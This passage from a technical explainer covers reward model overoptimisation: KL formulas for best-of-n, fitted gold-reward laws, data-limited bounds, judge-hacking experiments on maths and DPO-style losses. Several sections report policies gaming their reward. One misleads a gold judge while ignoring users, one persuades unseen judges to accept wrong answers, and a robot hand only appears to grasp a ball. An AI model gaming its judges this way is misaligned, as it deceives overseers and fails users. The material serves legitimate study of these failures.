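$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,G_{(i)}.$$

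### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

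$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb E[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under this density. The divergence is 0.19 nats for $n=2$, 1.4 for 10, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, the largest value in the experiment.

The derivation treats every response as having a negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible responses and they are equally likely, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually close for them when $n$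 is moderate, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

### The two fitted laws

Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method and reward model. In both laws, $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ how strongly the curve bends down.

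A result by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, helps to explain the square root. Light optimisation reweights each response by $e^{t\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy reward and $t$ is small. The true reward then rises by about $t\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\hat r)$, and the KL divergence is about $t^2\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Eliminating $t$ gives

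$$\text{gain}\approx\frac{\sqrt2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\hat r)}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The next term in the expansion is proportional to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ itself, so the gain has the same form as the best-of-n law, $Ad+Bd^2$. This argument holds only close to the reference policy, and further out the evidence for the law is empirical.

Under each law, gold reward peaks where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $a-2bd=0$, so $d=a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$, so $d=e^{a/b-1}$. (For best-of-n, $a/2b$ is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although a figure caption in the paper gives it as the maximum gold score.) The table gives a numerical example for each law, with coefficients chosen only for illustration.

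| | Best-of-n | Example: $a=1$, $b=0.2$ | Reinforcement learning | Example: $a=1$, $b=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | $a^2/4b^2$ | 6.25 nats | $e^{2a/b-2}$ | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | 1.25 | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the whole gain is lost | $a^2/b^2$ | 25 nats | $e^{2a/b}$ | 148 nats |

In the best-of-n example, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $n$ is about 1,400, and has fallen only to 1.16 by $n=60{,}000$. Halving $b$ would move the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n with a good reward model may therefore never reach its peak in practice. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports no fall in gold reward up to $n=256$, or about 4.5 nats, and looks for one with reinforcement learning instead.

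Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it by running the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, where it still fitted. They chose the reinforcement learning law by trying several forms on the data. This law cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives with a finite slope there either predicted the later part of the curve worse or needed an extra coefficient. Neither law describes the proxy reward well.

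### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models did better. In the best-of-n law, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning law, one value of $a$ fitted every size and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew, which makes the peak higher and later. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

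Newer models show a similar benefit from size. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Three different policies were trained against these judges. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones generally delayed the fall in gold reward and led to a higher peak. But every policy was badly overoptimised by the end of training, even those trained against the largest judge.

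Reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for the effect of data, though Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one that combines data and divergence.

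A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not determine how much optimisation it can withstand, so developers may still need to measure how gold reward changes with optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that accuracy does determine this, but later work gives reasons for doubt. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained against the reasoning judges had a lower peak gold rating. The researchers used different training methods for the two kinds of judge, so reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with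 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicts how well it works with best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, the result also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. A plausible reason is that best-of-n only selects among responses the reference policy already produces, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses that the benchmark never included.

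The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. Raychev and colleagues did find that larger policies peaked earlier under their reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the gold rating peaked around training step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. Under judges that answered directly, larger policies did better. The two studies are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues measure progress by KL divergence, and Raychev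 and colleagues by training steps.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

KL divergence gives smooth and predictable curves for a single optimisation method, but it cannot be used to tell which of two methods has optimised harder. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise gold reward and to overoptimise. Divergence grows like $\log n$ for best-of-n, whereas it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

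KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain greeting, and training happens to make the policy always use it. That alone adds $\log100\approx4.6$ nats. If the greeting affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, both stay the same. By the formula for best-of-n, choosing the best of about 270 responses gives the same KL divergence. A change that adds far less KL divergence can matter much more. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, removing those answers adds only $-\log0.99\approx0.01$ nats.

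The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective earns the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, but policies trained in practice fall short of it. A policy that Choi and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation gained about half as much as the exact solution would have at the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. Proxy reward is a more natural measure of optimisation here than KL divergence, because both methods optimise it directly. But its scale depends on the reward model, so it is hard to use for comparing runs with different reward models. Adding a KL penalty changed how far training went but not the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

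### The gold model's own errors

The gold model is also a proxy. If $G$ is its score, the error of a proxy reward model splits into two parts:

$$\hat R-R=(\hat R-G)+(G-R).$$

The experiment measures the first part and assumes the second is zero. The second part includes everything the gold model failed to learn from people and any mismatch between what people marked as better and what they wanted. The experiment can show how overoptimisation arises when one model learns from another, but the size of the effect with real people could be quite different.

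An example from the paper shows that the second part is not zero. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response the proxy scored highest among 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy scored an explanation of potholes highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, so the extra search improved the answer by the gold model's measure.

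A rising gold score does not rule out overoptimisation, because heavy optimisation can exploit the gold judge's errors on a large scale. Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning, and the gold scores of policies trained against these judges kept rising. But one such policy had learned to mislead the gold judge. In all 100 of its outputs that the researchers inspected, it avoided doing what the user asked and used text that made judges rate the response highly anyway. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help. When the judges were trained without the gold judge's reasoning, gold scores rose and then fell as usual. Imitating the reasoning may have given the smaller judges the gold judge's weaknesses, so that text that fooled them also fooled the gold judge.

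The original experiment also used cleaner labels than people provide, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled the winner, even when the two scores were almost equal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested noisy labels by making the choice between two responses random when their scores were close, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable gold reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, though the fit was looser. A shared human habit, such as preferring longer answers, would not average out as random noise does.

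The original experiments used versions of GPT-3, which are small and old by current standards, but researchers have since repeated the design with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) extends the design to repeated rounds of retraining. These studies make it unlikely that the effect is specific to GPT-3, but they still use a model as the standard of quality.

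### Checking with a second judge

Researchers can reduce their dependence on one gold model by also scoring the results with another. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses two gold reward models and a separate language-model judge, and its main comparisons have the same direction under all three. Rescoring can also weaken a result. Raychev and colleagues took the best policies trained against their direct and reasoning judges and asked a different, larger model to compare the stories. It preferred those from the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), so the test was too small to confirm or refute the gold judge's preference. The gold rating also did not reflect a lack of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

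*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, calls it circular to evaluate a policy with the same family of judges that supplied its reward. It recommends an unrelated judge, human evaluations or a task with checkable answers. But even unrelated judges may share errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares several judges on factual questions. Most of the other judges rejected 61% to 88% of the correct answers that one judge had rejected, but only 16% to 36% of the correct ones it had accepted. If the judges made their mistakes independently, the two ranges would be about the same.

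Training can increase the effect of errors that judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy trained to satisfy three judges also became better at persuading a fourth that was not used in training. The fourth judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 56% to 85%, while the policy's true accuracy did not change. The policy that Liu and colleagues inspected also beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence that a policy has improved than disagreement is that something is wrong.

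### Human ratings

Choi and colleagues use human ratings as the true reward and collect them before any optimisation to keep the cost down. Several people rate each item in a fixed set, such as summaries or translations. The researchers estimate $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items, then predict how much human-rated quality would rise on the remaining items if a developer gave more weight to those with a high proxy score. These predictions were more accurate than those based on $A$ alone.

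If the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, the first term predicts a gain of $\sqrt2\times0.5\times\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.22$ standard deviations at 0.1 nats. The researchers checked their predictions only up to that divergence, which is less than the 0.19 nats produced by choosing the better of two responses. A negative $B$ means the gains are starting to slow, not that they will turn into losses. The method can therefore show whether a proxy is worth optimising lightly, but not where heavy optimisation will start to do harm.

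Direct human comparisons of optimised responses do not have this limit, but they are costly, and people can judge only what they notice. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. The hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Human raters would have counted that as a success.

### Tasks with checkable answers

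A program can easily measure the true reward on a mathematics problem with a known answer, without relying on anyone's judgement. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a language-model judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table gives results on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

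| Source of reward | Policy | Share the judge accepts | Share actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo judge, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
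| The correct answers | 1.5 billion | no judge | 61% → 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was correct except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. As a control, shown in the last row of the table, Wang rewarded both policies for correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on a 500-problem test, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even in the control, so its lack of progress under the best judges may have had another cause.

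None of the judges produced a clear initial gain in these tests, which scored each model's single most probable answer. But accuracy on random samples generated during training rose and then fell under almost every judge. Wang checked four of these cases at step 50 and found that most of the early rise came from the models choosing their usual answer more consistently. For the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose by 23 points on random samples but by only 3.5 on the most probable answers, too little to distinguish from no change. Anyone who had measured only the random samples would have seen the familiar rise and fall and thought that the policy had at first become better at mathematics.

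Automatic checking also produces errors. Wang reviewed 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the checking program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 17. Larger problems arise when passing the check is only part of what people want. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked software project maintainers to review code changes that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some coding benchmarks reject valid solutions because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every correct solution.

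## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons has to decide how hard to optimise against the reward model trained on them. The laws fitted in 2022 do not include the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use a simple model of the problem to derive a law that includes both this number and the KL divergence. Under this law, the largest possible gain in true reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence until it reaches a ceiling, which rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

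### Choosing among responses with random rewards

The model has a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ is the share of the stock that could answer it. The developer has $M$ comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. The developer chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt.

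The reference policy chooses among relevant responses without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The optimised policy can use the comparisons in any way it likes, but its KL divergence from the reference policy may average at most $K$ nats. The theorem limits its gain, which is its expected true reward minus $\mu$:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. No policy can score higher on that objective than the exact solution, which scores $\beta\log Z$. With $R-\mu$ as the reward, this means that for any $\beta>0$

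$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[R-\mu]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(R-\mu)/\beta}\big].$$

Now average both sides over prompts, rewards and comparisons. The logarithm is concave, so moving the average inside it can only raise the right-hand side. The reference policy ignores rewards, so the reward of its choice is normal and $e^{(R-\mu)/\beta}$ averages $e^{s^2/2\beta^2}$. Therefore

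$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\beta K+\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=s/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$. A policy can gain at most $2s$ with a divergence of 2 nats and at most $4s$ with 8 nats, so doubling the limit takes four times the divergence.

The limit from $M$ needs only a count of responses. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt. They carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the highest value of $R_i-\mu$ among the relevant compared responses, or zero if none is positive. For any $t>0$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses, so

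$$e^{t\,\mathbb E[Z]}\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[e^{tZ}\big]\;\le\;1+2pM\,e^{t^2s^2/2}\;\le\;(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2s^2/2}.$$

Applying Jensen's inequality, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb E[Z]\le\log(1+2pM)/t+ts^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ turns this bound into $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The bound grows slowly, like the expected maximum of many normal draws, which also governs the optimiser's curse.

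The ceiling would be the same if each comparison gave the exact rewards of both responses, so it also holds when labels contain random errors. The table gives the ceiling and the KL divergence beyond which the data, not $K$, limit the gain.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if $p=1$ | KL divergence | Ceiling if $p=0.01$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.90s$ | 7.6 nats | $2.47s$ | 3.0 nats |
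| 100,000 | $4.94s$ | 12.2 nats | $3.90s$ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | $5.39s$ | 14.5 nats | $4.45s$ | 9.9 nats |

A thousand times as many comparisons would multiply the ceiling by only about 1.4 if every response is relevant, and by 1.8 if 1% are.

### An older bound on bias

Bounds that use the square root of an information measure come from work on misleading statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who calculates many estimates and reports one. If each estimate has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error of the reported one is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$. Here $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on them. If the analyst reports the highest of 100 estimates for equally good options, $I=\log100$ and the bound is $3.03\sigma$.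 If the analyst instead picks one of the top ten at random, $I=\log10$ and the bound is $2.15\sigma$.

The formula limits the optimism gap because the analyst's choice depends on noise. It limits the benefit in the alignment model, where the choice depends on true rewards.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that the $K$ bound holds for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and points out that no algorithm can exceed it. Somewhat heavier tails allow an extra gain proportional to $K$, so optimisation can achieve more when the reference policy occasionally writes something outstanding.

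### How close a policy can come

To show that the upper bound is roughly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which ranks them completely. For each prompt, the policy randomly draws up to $e^K$ of the relevant ranked responses and picks the best, which uses at most $K$ nats. For fixed $p$ and large $K$ and $M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound.

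At practical sizes the gap can be larger. With 1,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the design ranks 44 responses, and the best of them is about $2.2s$ better than average, compared with a ceiling of $3.9s$. A knockout tournament would find the best of 1,001 responses with the same number of comparisons and gain $3.24s$. But the theorem doesn't cover tournaments, because it assumes that the developer fixes all the pairs in advance, and the pairs in each round of a tournament depend on the results of the previous one.

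With noisy labels, the construction ranks responses by their share of wins. The proof shows that the resulting loss goes to zero as data accumulate, but its bound on the loss is loose. If the label noise is on the same scale as the spread of rewards, the bound falls below one standard deviation only at around $10^{70}$ comparisons. Evidence that noisy labels are tolerable at realistic dataset sizes therefore has to come from experiments.

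Collecting comparisons during training can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on preferences simulated by a larger reward model. The first method collected every comparison from the starting policy. The second updated the policy and reward model after each batch of 64 prompts, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the second method performed as well as the first did with 200,000. This is probably partly because it compared responses from an improving policy, which the theorem also excludes.

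In the formula with $p=1$, a tenfold saving in labels, equivalent to going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000, raises the ceiling by only 10%. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected in advance. That thousandfold saving would raise the ceiling by 22%.

### Testing the growth with data

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs.

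They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the responses by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective without training a policy. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of optimisation, and fitted curves of the form $a+bf(M)$ to these peaks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for, in seven of the ten settings.

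| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | clean | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
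| 1.7 billion | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | clean | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The $\sqrt{\log M}$ form also fitted best in the other three settings, all with clean labels. Its $R^2$ was 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the largest proxy under best-of-n.

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits nearly as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

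The two curves are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the experiment. In the middle of that range, the square-root curve departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by about 4% of its total rise. The choice matters more for extrapolation. If both curves passed through the same end points, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to a billion would produce 2.0 times the observed rise under the square root and 2.3 times under the plain logarithm.

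The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered 1,000. Adding more labels on the same prompts might help less. They also found each peak using gold rewards on the test prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

The good fit supports the shape of the law more than the mechanism behind it. The test prompts were new, so practically none of their candidate responses had appeared in a comparison. Under the model, that would mean $p=0$ and no gain. The proxies improved the responses anyway because a neural network learns what good answers have in common, whereas in the model a comparison reveals nothing about other responses. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. The true rewards were not normally distributed either, as the gold scores were skewed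 towards low values in all four prompts that the researchers examined.

The formula fits less well with an older result on small datasets. It predicts that the first few comparisons bring the fastest gains, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

### A ceiling without a decline

The theorem explains why gains run out, but not why true reward falls. The proxy in its construction is the *posterior mean*, the average true reward of a response given all the comparisons:

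$$\hat r_i=\mathbb E[R_i\mid\text{comparisons}].$$

The policy depends on the true rewards only through the comparisons, so the expected true reward of its choice equals the expected proxy reward. The optimism gap is zero on average, for the same reason that shrunken estimates remain correct on average after selection. A larger $K$ gives the policy more options and removes none, so in this model further optimisation cannot lower the expected true reward, although raising $K$ far above $\log(1+2pM)$ is wasteful.

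Real reward models have no such guarantee. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the reward model has a small average squared error on the reference policy's responses, and prove that best-of-n can then get worse once $n$ passes a threshold. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response with probability 1 in 1,000, and the reward model gives that response the top score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This mistake adds only 0.001 to the average squared error. Best-of-n returns the response 1% of the time with $n=10$, 63% with $n=1{,}000$ and almost always with $n=10{,}000$.

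The model also assumes that a response nobody compared is worth $\mu$ on average, as much as the reference policy's own choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem but assumes instead that most of the outcomes a very capable system could bring about are far worse than the results of acting at random, which does little damage. Strong optimisation of a proxy then leads to disaster unless the proxy contains a great deal of information about the true reward.

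In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, one outcome in a million is safe, and a capable system can bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a million. To reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the system needs a proxy with about 9 bits of information for each of a million contingencies. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least nine million comparisons. This figure assumes that the outcomes' rewards are independent, which prevents the system from generalising. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, but they analyse only a special form of generalisation. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the optimisation is light enough.

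### Setting the KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would then support 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many responses. The all-pairs construction supports only half that increase, about 1.2 nats. The curves fitted in the experiment give the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, so they do not settle how much more optimisation the extra comparisons support.

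The formula gives a poor estimate of the level of $K$. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, and lowering it from 1 to 0.01 reduces $K$ by 4.6 nats. Even with $p=1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the upper bound allows useful optimisation up to 12.2 nats, while the all-pairs construction runs out of ranked responses at 6.1 nats.

A budget found for best-of-n also does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the two methods use KL divergence very differently. A developer can do a pilot run with the same training method, find where trusted ratings of the outputs peak, and use the logarithmic rule only to decide how far to raise $K$ when more comparisons arrive. The size of that increase is also uncertain for reinforcement learning.

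## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so each reward function has one best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* inverts this relationship to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the preference comparisons. This removes the separate proxy reward, but overoptimisation still occurs. As these policies move further from the reference policy, their responses first improve and then get worse.

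### The reward model inside the policy

Taking the logarithm of the exact solution, $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels from that difference. For a comparison in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$, let

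$$u=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is then $\sigma(u)$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(u)$ over the recorded comparisons. This is the loss that developers use to train a reward model, with the policy's *implicit reward*, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in place of the reward model's score. If the policy can be any probability distribution, the implicit reward can match any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

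Each training step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma(-u)$, so the pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order get the largest weights. The policy does not need to generate responses during training.

DPO is end-to-end in that a single stage of training turns comparisons into a policy. But its loss measures how well the policy predicts annotators' choices, whereas end-to-end training for routes or stock orders measures the results of the model's decisions. In that respect DPO is closer to forecast-then-optimise, with algebra replacing the optimiser. An unrestricted policy is always the exact solution for its own implicit reward, so any error in that reward is already in the policy.

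### Three losses

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that RLHF relies on two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it assumes that the reward model will generalise to the responses the policy produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first.

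DPO has trouble when preferences are one-sided. If a pair appears only once in the data, one response has won every recorded comparison, and the DPO loss keeps falling as $u$, the shift in the log-odds between the two responses, grows. With $\beta=0.1$, predicting the choice with 90% probability takes a shift of 22 nats, and 99% takes 46. No finite shift minimises the loss, so the penalty coefficient $\beta$ cannot stop the policy from moving. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises the original argument that a separately learned reward function provides regularisation, and that without it DPO may end up always giving the same response.

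Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, maximises a probability instead of a score. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to a response drawn from some fixed policy. Under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar p(y)/\tau}$. Since $\bar p$ lies between 0 and 1, the log-odds between two responses shift from their reference value by at most $1/\tau$. A third method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), uses a loss that stops decreasing at a fixed margin. Up to scaling, the three losses for one comparison are as follows.

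| Method | Loss | As $u$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | always falls |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | falls to zero at $u=1$ and stays there |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | falls until $u=1$, then rises |

With $\beta=0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest at a shift of 10 nats and pulls the policy back if the shift grows larger. But all three losses depend only on the relative probabilities of the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO can therefore keep the ratio between them close to its original value while each probability moves far from its value under the reference policy.

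### Quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the first systematic test of overoptimisation in these methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate good summaries, then trained it for one epoch, a single pass through the comparisons. They tested all 63 combinations of three losses, seven values of $\beta$ and three model sizes. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 new posts with human-written ones. The researchers used the win rate, the share of the policy's summaries that GPT-4 preferred, as a stand-in for the true reward.

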